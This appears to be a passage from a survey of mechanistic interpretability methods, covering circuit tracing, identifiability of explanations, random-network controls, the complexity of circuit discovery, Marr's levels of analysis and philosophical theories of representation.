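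Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the sentences about Mary and John and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Restricting the maps therefore makes the claim somewhat more informative. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also supply part of the solution.

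Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this test matters most. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows. But they argue that most claims that a network implements one of these algorithms explain little, because researchers want to know what the network will do in cases they haven't tried.

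Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general algorithm, the ability should carry over to pairs of arrows. A map built around the original pictures gives no reason to expect that. They also cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

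It remains unclear how strict the limits on maps should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of limited size. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form that such maps would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. Testing on new inputs is the safer requirement because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how a network stores information, though several different explanations can still pass.

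Patching along even a simple linear direction can mislead researchers. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later part uses it. The second is always 0, though raising it would make the model answer in French. An English prompt therefore gives (−1, 0) and a French one gives (1, 0). If a researcher patches the French value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) into the English run, the English activations move by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The model now answers in French because the patch has raised the second activation, which never changes in ordinary use. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction normally carries the language. Replacing both activations with those from the French run, (1, 0), would have had no effect.

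Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov's group trained and tested its directions. The arithmetic is not in dispute, so researchers who patch a direction should check whether its components vary and have an effect in normal runs.

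### Circuit tracing

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to make this faster and to include the MLPs. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs. At each layer, the transcoder describes the MLP's input with a few features from a large dictionary and uses them to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose features researchers can label.

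The largest version of the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The features then affect one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate each one's contribution and draw an attribution graph. But the graph doesn't explain the errors or why attention went where it did, so it would miss the main function of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, which is to change where the name movers attend.

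A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. The graph for the Dallas prompt included an intermediate "Texas" step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this step in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features in their place. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because a general disruption would be very unlikely to produce California's capital.

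Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes, so they show what the method can find but not how well it works on a typical prompt.

Some graphs may also leave out steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model whose actual computation was known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. Training favours this because it penalises active features, and one early feature can write directly to many later layers. This bias would tend to hide a step like "Texas", so it doesn't undermine the Dallas result. But a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model skips them.

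Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, reports that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests it on a behaviour of GPT-2 small that an earlier study had partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

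Goodfire's transcoder had almost 590,000 features and matched the model's next token 59% of the time. Some of the features were relevant, but they were harder to summarise neatly than the neurons had been. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

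The researchers chose these features using a single prompt, and thought that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured only each feature's contribution to the scores, without intervening on any feature. Their results therefore can't show whether the untidiness comes from GPT-2 or from the transcoder.

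## When several explanations fit, or none should

Two explanations of how a network works can disagree and still both pass every test anyone has run. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Statisticians use a related idea, identifiability. A mechanistic explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the evidence and meets the criteria.

Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of how this can fail. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either part alone is enough to produce it. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting every part outside it to 0.

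| | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Output if X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output if X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | No | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B. Only the interventions in the last two columns single out the circuit with both parts. If ten parts copied X instead of two, 1,023 circuits would be faithful and ten would tie for smallest.

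Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, and it happens in real models. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name mover heads take over when a researcher ablates the usual ones. The remedy is to intervene in more ways. Several explanations can also fit because researchers allow them to be too flexible, as with non-linear maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network. The remedy then is to restrict which explanations count.

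### Searching small networks exhaustively

Nobody can list all the rival explanations in a large model. Méloux and colleagues therefore draw on an earlier exhaustive search of networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to list them all. The search covered both of the usual strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that carry it out.

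Neither strategy gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Requiring circuits to be both faithful and minimal still left many incompatible ones. Some random networks yielded explanations too.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Part P is 1 if at least one input is 1, and part Q is 1 if both are. The output part might compute "P and not Q", or it might compute "P and Q differ". Both rules give the same answer in every state the network normally enters, because Q is never 1 while P is 0. If a researcher intervenes to set Q to 1 and P to 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 1.

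Language models raise the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour, depending on how they analyse the model. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

### A dispute about rearranging cards

One disagreement of this kind went through three rounds, and concerned small networks that learned to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Given rearrangements *x* and *y*, the network has to score all 120 candidates for the result of doing *y* and then *x*. Clock addition is a simpler group,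 so this work followed directly from the study of the adding network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the first two explanations. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for *x* and *y*, and compares the product with each candidate. These matrices multiply in the same way as the rearrangements combine. The waves in the adding network fit this description because their cosines and sines are the entries of rotation matrices. In the card networks, each neuron's weights were built from the entries of one family of matrices.

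Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a different algorithm, in which each neuron helps to rule out answers. For example, a neuron may track whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place 4. One of its inputs depends on where *y* moves that card, and the other on the place from which *x* moves a card to place 4. If these places are the same, the inputs cancel. Otherwise the neuron can fire, which favours the answers that do not move the card in place 1 to place 4.

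Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described the neurons correctly but had missed how they work together. The missing structure was a set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle among themselves. In one type of circuit there is a vector for each place, and the network in effect gives each place a number *n*. Their formula for a candidate answer *z* then simplifies to:

$$\text{score}(z) = C - \sum_j \max\left(0,\; n_{r(j)} - n_{y(j)}\right)$$

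Here *y*(*j*) is the place where *y* puts card *j*, and *r*(*j*) is the place from which *x* would move the card to where *z* puts it. *C* is the same for every answer.

As an example with three cards, suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 0, 1 and 3. First *y* swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, then *x* swaps those in places 2 and 3. The table shows how to calculate the penalty for wrongly answering that every card ends up where it started.

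| Card | Where *y* puts it | Where it would have to be | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place 2 (number 1) | Place 1 (number 0) | max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 |
| 2 | Place 1 (number 0) | Place 3 (number 3) | max(0, 3 − 0) = 3 |
| 3 | Place 3 (number 3) | Place 2 (number 1) | max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 |

The wrong answer loses 3 points. The right answer has no penalty because each card is already where it has to be. Every wrong answer loses points as long as the places have different numbers. The differences always add up to zero, so if any of them is not zero, at least one must be positive.

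This shows how neurons that only add numbers and replace negative results with zero could multiply matrices, which Chughtai had not explained. It also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first family and 100 for the second.

### What settled it

Interventions did not settle the dispute. Stander and colleagues had run several, and the results were consistent with their explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not have worked that way, the results still fit that explanation.

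Wu and colleagues instead tested each explanation by writing programs that use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. With Stander's explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for each of the 100 networks they trained. With the new explanation, it was at least 95% for 45 of them, and the program took about a third of the time needed to try every pair.

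This is strong evidence for the new explanation in those networks. The failure of Stander's explanation is weaker evidence against that explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also gave a guarantee of 0% for about half of the networks. They found that many of these networks departed from it, for instance by lacking some of the necessary neurons. The dispute is therefore settled for only about half of the networks. Even so, it shows that rival explanations are sometimes incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism, and that a more detailed explanation can replace both.

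### The dead salmon

In other cases there is nothing to explain. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Several spots in its brain seemed to respond. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots in a scan, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, about 500 will look active by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's apparent responses. *Go Figure* (2025) reports that many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the results before this correction.

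Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. They use "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. SAEs have produced such explanations for random networks. Saliency maps can also still look plausible after a network's weights have been randomised.

Correcting for the number of tests is not enough here, because a random network can give results far better than chance. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If there are *B* copies, and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained network, then:

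$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. If 4 of 100 copies match the trained network, *p* is 5/101, just under the conventional limit of 5%. Even 20 copies can be enough, since *p* is 1/21 if none of them matches the trained network.

They tried this on three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies.
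- **Parts of speech.** Probes for whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers.
- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

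These results undermine the claim that BERT's layers computed the information about sentiment or parts of speech. They do not show that BERT lacks this information, since much of it comes with the words themselves.

The choice of control also matters. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the trained embeddings, as in the geography test, isolates what the later layers add. Méloux and colleagues mention other controls, such as shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model.

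### Interpretability as statistical inference

Random controls catch false discoveries, but they cannot choose between A and B in the two-path network, where both parts really do copy the input. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, much as a statistician treats an average calculated from a sample. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error over those questions:

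$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

*D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If a single explanation has the smallest error, it is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. For example, someone who had tested the two-path network only on ordinary inputs would report that either path is enough.

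Interchange intervention accuracy already fits this scheme. The questions are swaps of activations, *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and the accuracy is 1 − *L*. Researchers test only a sample of the possible swaps and usually report one figure, so the proposal would add a measure of uncertainty. They could estimate this by repeating the calculation on different samples, often without running the model again.

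Méloux and colleagues concede that a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Their scheme only makes that choice visible. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### When the dataset supplies the meaning

A neuron can respond to something real and still be misinterpreted. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Méloux and colleagues cite an illusion that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021, in which the apparent meaning of neurons in BERT could change when the sentences came from a different dataset.

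Suppose a neuron responds to any text about things breaking down. In a collection of car reviews, the sentences that activate it most might all concern engine trouble, and in a collection of novels, divorce. Each set of sentences suggests a clear but overly narrow meaning. Comparison with a random network might not expose the mistake, because the trained neuron really does respond to those sentences. Researchers would have to use several datasets or look for texts on which their description fails.

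### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if only one circuit meets the criteria, finding it may be impractical. The 512 neurons of the adding network have 2⁵¹² subsets, a number with 155 digits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examined whether any method could avoid checking every subset. They proved that many versions of the task of finding a circuit are intractable for plain MLPs, without attention.

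One version of the problem is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This is NP-hard. If a method could always solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, then every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, could also be solved in polynomial time. NP would then equal P, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different, and if they are, no polynomial-time method can always find the smallest circuit exactly.

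The task may stay hard even when the circuit is small. Trying every set of ten neurons to find a circuit of that size takes a time that grows roughly with the tenth power of the network's size. In a better method, the circuit's size would affect only a separate factor, so the time might grow as 2¹⁰ times the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues showed that many versions of the task have no such method unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are the same. The assumption that they differ is stronger and less secure than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but nobody has shown the reverse. Many versions also stay hard when an approximate answer will do.

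Some weaker goals are easy. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and has at least one part whose removal destroys it. Suppose someone lists 1,024 neurons and removes them in order. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron destroys it. A researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit, though many of them may be unnecessary.

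The hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but training may rarely produce those networks. Airlines routinely solve large scheduling problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases that arise in practice have helpful structure. Researchers also use methods that don't guarantee the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, CircuitLasso, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it examines in the model. Such methods are practical, but nobody knows how much larger their circuits are than the smallest possible ones.

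### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that having several explanations can be harmless if they match on everything that matters. The rules "P and not Q" and "P and Q differ" give different results only in a state that the network never enters by itself, so either works for predicting its ordinary behaviour. This reply fits the pragmatic view, shared by Méloux and colleagues, that explanations are models for prediction and control.

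It works only if the explanations also agree about the results of the planned interventions. Suppose the two-path network controls a dangerous behaviour, and a developer has found the circuit that contains only A. The developer would expect ablating A to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue through B.

Another reply is that scientists often face several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Simplicity helps when the explanations are too flexible, because it rules out maps that contain the whole algorithm. It does not help with the two-path network, where A and B are equally simple. It even favours the wrong answer there, because each of the smallest circuits leaves out half of the mechanism.

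Those who believe that a network has one true algorithm can accept all of this, but Méloux and colleagues point out that such believers still need evidence that singles it out. Each new kind of intervention can rule out explanations that had fitted perfectly, and explanations already ruled out stay ruled out. But in a large model, a second path may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

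## Levels of analysis and representation, borrowed from cognitive science

Two explanations of the same behaviour do not always compete, because they may answer different questions. Cognitive scientists often sort these questions into three levels, which the vision researcher David Marr described in 1982. Some interpretability researchers have adopted Marr's levels, and nearly all have adopted the idea, also from the study of minds, that internal states represent things.

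### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, recalls losing hope that the brain could be explained by working out what its cells do. He had proposed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is a simple memory device for learning movements. Even if he was right, knowing this would not be enough to program a mechanical arm. Finding a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view, would be similarly disappointing because it would not explain what the cell is for or how the brain could build it from simpler cells.

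Marr concluded that researchers also had to analyse the task itself, and used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds up prices, and it adds instead of multiplying because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods makes no difference.
- Splitting the goods into two piles does not change the total.
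- Returning an item cancels its price.

Addition on a clock with 113 hours also obeys all of these rules, so Marr isn't quite right that they define addition. To exclude a till that goes back to zero at 113, we need another rule, such as that a one-penny item always raises the bill by exactly a penny. Even at this level, a plausible set of requirements can fit more than one operation.

The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine adds. Most cash registers use ordinary decimal numbers, start with the last digit and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The choice of representation matters because it makes some information easy to use and other information harder to use. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but harder to see whether it is a power of 2, which is easy in binary. The level of physical implementation covers what carries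 out the algorithm. A child with pencil and paper can use the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

Marr thought the levels constrain one another only loosely, so a phenomenon may need explaining at only one or two of them. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical workings of the eye. But some line drawings of a cube seem to flip between two orientations, and a satisfying explanation has to include the fact that both are plausible readings of the drawing.

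### How a model might recall a fact

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply Marr's levels to language models. Their example is factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, they describe this as completing a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here (France, capital, ?).

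A computational explanation should also cover why the model does this. Shagrir and Bechtel complain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that philosophers have overlooked this half of Marr's computational level. Vilas and colleagues suggest that factual recall develops where people expect truthful answers, as they do from a chatbot. That is only part of the reason, because much of a model's training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A model that repeats a popular misconception has failed to recall the facts but may have predicted the text well.

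Vilas and colleagues adapt the algorithm from a proposal by Bilal Chughtai's group. The subject, the relation and the combination of the two each raise the scores of words associated with them, and the model picks the word with the highest total score. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Raised by "France" | Raised by "capital" | Raised by both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
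| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A model could instead look up a single stored entry for "capital of France". Both algorithms give "Paris", but they fail differently. If a researcher suppressed everything that depends on "France", the algorithm in the table would leave Paris and Rome tied on 2, while the lookup would leave no preference for capitals. Marr relied on similar evidence when experiments on human vision showed that the brain does not use the first algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for matching the images from the two eyes. They replaced the algorithm but kept their description of the task.

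Vilas and colleagues add a level for primitives, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. Their candidate here is a memory made of pairs, each with a key that detects a pattern and a value that supplies associated information. An MLP can work this way:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

The key *k*ᵢ is a row of the MLP's first matrix, and the value *v*ᵢ is the matching column of its second. If the activations *h* match the key, the MLP adds a multiple of the value to the residual stream. The hypothesis about implementation is that MLPs in the middle layers do this at the word "France". It predicts that in a trained model, but not an untrained one, some keys respond strongly to subjects like "France" and their values raise the scores of words like "Paris".

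This account puts weights and activations at the lowest level and does not mention computer chips. That fits the comparison with compiled software, in which Olah treats the network's architecture as the machine that runs the program.

### Does psychology need the parts?

Philosophers disagree about whether the right algorithm for factual recall would be a complete explanation if the parts that carry it out hadn't been found. The disagreement began with psychology. Robert Cummins proposed in 1983 that psychologists explain complex abilities by functional analysis, which splits them into simpler ones. Jerry Fodor had argued earlier that very different physical systems can share a psychological property, so generalisations about psychology could hold for all of them even if no generalisation about neurons did.

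A 1969 memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, described in Rumana's *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (2025), shows the appeal of this view. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, and then had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether it had or not. Sternberg inferred that they always checked the whole list, because people who stopped at a match would be faster on average when there was one. With six numbers on the list, people who stopped at a match would need 3.5 comparisons on average to find one, but six to rule one out. A search of the whole list explains the response times without mentioning any part of the brain.

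Piccinini and Craver (2011) reply in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that such an explanation is only a mechanism sketch, because a comparison cannot happen without something that does the comparing. They hold that psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms.

Critics have raised several objections to this view. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver give reasons why functional analyses *should* be mechanism sketches but do not show that they are. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) points out that psychological and neuroscientific models use different basic concepts and are tested by different experiments, so they may not fit together neatly.

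Rumana thinks each side is right about some explanations. The parts matter if we want to explain everything about one event, such as one participant's answer on one trial. They may not matter if we want to explain a general pattern of behaviour, or answer a narrow question such as why the response times were equal. Rumana also suggests that the dispute depends on what a task is. If a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it, functional analysis includes something that mechanistic explanation leaves out.

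If psychology is independent in Fodor's sense, researchers could use careful experiments on language models' answers to explain how the models recall facts, and the explanation might also cover models with a different architecture. Looking inside the models would be useful but optional. If Piccinini and Craver are right, that explanation would remain a sketch until someone located its steps in a network.

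Safety researchers can hardly avoid identifying the parts of a network's mechanism, because two algorithms that have always given the same answers may give different ones in an untested situation. Networks trained on modular addition, as on a clock, learned different mechanisms for the same sums. Researchers also have less excuse for stopping at an incomplete account of the mechanism, since the inside of a network is much easier to examine than the inside of a brain. The higher levels of analysis are still useful. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Sander van Bree combines them with mechanisms by treating the computations as what researchers need to explain and the mechanism as what explains them.

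### Lessons from cognitive neuroscience

Vilas and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes that neuroscientists have already made. One is to assume that locating something explains it. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood those circuits much better once they had hypotheses about the steps involved. Similarly, researchers had traced factual knowledge in language models to middle-layer MLPs, but later experiments showed that editing those MLPs did not always change the facts as expected. *Three levels for large language model cognition* compares labelling a direction as a concept to finding Marr's grandmother cell.

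Another mistake is to expect enough low-level detail to yield an explanation. Some neuroscientists hoped that complete maps of the brain's connections would show how it produces cognitive abilities. Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that such approaches "overpromised and underdelivered". Circuits rarely match the steps of an algorithm one to one. Researchers who claim to start without a theory also still have to choose which parts to record and which behaviour to study.

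Vilas and colleagues recommend working at all levels at once, so that findings at one level narrow the possible explanations at the others. Researchers can use what they know about the task to decide which steps to look for, and what they know about the architecture to rule out tasks that a transformer cannot perform. Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would be very likely to fail. Researchers can check how severe a test is by trying it on a system whose design they already know. Others have sorted the tools for analysing brains and artificial networks by Marr's levels, so that researchers in both fields can share them.

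This is sensible advice, but its support is mostly historical. Vilas and colleagues reorganise existing research on factual recall to show how their framework would apply. They do not compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't, so we can't tell how much it would improve explanations.

Their framework gives behavioural experiments a larger role than many interpretability researchers do. A classifier that separates animals from objects may rely on the animals themselves or on the grass behind them. Testing it on a picture of a cow in a living room could show which, before anyone spends months looking for neurons that represent animals.

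Williams and colleagues make the same case with a phrase from William Bechtel, who advised scientists to look "down, around and up" for mechanisms, that is, roughly, down at the parts, around at how they fit together, and up at how the whole system behaves in its surroundings. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research. Studying behaviour can suggest mechanism sketches, and it also shows researchers what needs explaining.

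Research on whether language models can introspect shows how the two kinds of experiment can inform each other. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate, though a model could infer correct answers from what it had read about similar systems. Binder and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model had to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey then altered models' internal states directly to test whether they could detect the change. According to two philosophers who examined the results, the models could detect that something had changed, but the experiments did not show that they had direct access to what had changed.

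### The microprocessor test

Interpretability researchers have practical advantages over neuroscientists. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change any number in it as often as they like. Neuroscientists usually record from a small fraction of an animal's cells, get slightly different responses each time they repeat an experiment, and can remove a single cell cleanly only in some simple animals.

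But neuroscientists know more about what they are looking for. They can often work out what an organ is for from how it helps an animal survive, and they can compare related species. Interpretability researchers know a language model's training objective exactly, but they can infer little about what any one part contributes from the fact that the model was trained to predict the next token. They can also study a model's training history, as Nanda and colleagues did with the adding network, though Vilas and colleagues warn that ideas about evolution do not carry over easily. Neuroscientists also begin with cells and synapses as recognised parts, even if they argue about how to divide the brain into regions, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about whether to use neurons, directions or components of the weights as their basic units.

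In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can learn from complete access to a system without that kind of knowledge. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience, treating a transistor switching on as equivalent to a nerve cell firing.

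| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups with different roles, such as storing a state | How the chip processes information |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they perform simple functions such as adding |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
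| Look for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across many | The simple way in which transistors interact |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions | Other real influences, such as one from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall |
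| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with those signals |

The ablation result is the most relevant to interpretability. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have claimed to have discovered 186 transistors for particular games. Each result would replicate, but the interpretation would still be wrong.

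The study does not show that interpretability will fail in the same way. A game is a broad task that uses most of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording say that their ablations would have meant more if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out. Circuit researchers get similar control by using pairs of prompts that differ in a single name. The chip also reads each game from a separate memory, so nothing in its transistors could be specific to Donkey Kong, whereas a language model's weights hold both its general procedures and its knowledge of particular things. Jonas and Kording also did not try the kind of swap that tests a proposed algorithm. They thought that better hypotheses would have helped, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

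### What makes an internal state a representation

When researchers label a direction "Texas", they claim that it represents Texas. They need evidence about both the vehicle (the direction itself) and its content (what it stands for). An SAE may find a useful vehicle whose content the researcher mislabels. Machine learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for any pattern of activations, which makes it easy to overlook the claim about content.

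Philosophers have several theories of what determines a representation's content. Marr quotes Horace Barlow's description of a cell in the frog's eye that fires strongly when something like a small black disc moves back and forth nearby. A frog that sees the disc turns towards it, jumps and snaps. The theories differ on whether the cell represents bugs, food, or any small dark moving thing.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) groups the main answers into theories of information and theories of use. On an information theory, content depends on what the cell's activity correlates with. If only the frog's current surroundings count, then in a laboratory containing only discs, the cell seems to represent discs. Some philosophers appeal to function and count only the correlations that helped the frog's ancestors survive. The cell then represents bugs,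 and its response to a disc is an error. On a use theory, content depends on what the activity leads to, so the frog's snapping suggests that the cell represents food.

Chalmers notes that accounts of content based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while accounts based on use often leave several contents possible. Many recent theories therefore combine the two. Nicholas Shea, for example, holds that an internal state represents something only if it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. The relation can be a correlation, or it can be a correspondence, as when distances on a map match distances between towns.

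Interpretability researchers already use both kinds of evidence, often without naming the theory behind them. Anthropic found an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when text or images showed the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence about the information the feature carries. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which is evidence about how the model uses it. But other bridges can activate the feature too. When they do, either the model is making a mistake or the feature's content is broader than its label, and we can't tell which from a list of the examples that activate it most strongly.

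Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test. An internal state represents a property of the input, for a given task, if it meets three conditions:

- It carries information about the property.
- The model uses that information to perform the task.
- It can misrepresent the property.

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". If a probe can tell from some activations that the subject is plural, those activations carry that information. If changing them to the singular pattern makes the model choose "is", the model uses them. The model may also choose "is" without this intervention, because "cabinet" is singular. If the activations had the singular pattern when this happened, that misrepresentation would explain the mistake.

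Harding's conditions also expose weaknesses in existing methods. One method trains a probe for a property, removes the direction that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no such probe can find the property. If the model then does worse, this suggests that it was using the property. Harding argues that this method cannot distinguish the intended content from other content that correlates with it. If most plural subjects in the data came with words such as "many", the procedure might also remove information about those words, and either loss could explain the drop in performance.

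*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises the account for tying representation to a task, which it argues makes the resulting explanations less general. It also rejects the account's condition on misrepresentation. Harding includes that condition because accurate representations should explain success and inaccurate ones failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation can produce reliable success, as when an animal survives by fleeing from every rustle even though it is usually wrong that a predator is there.

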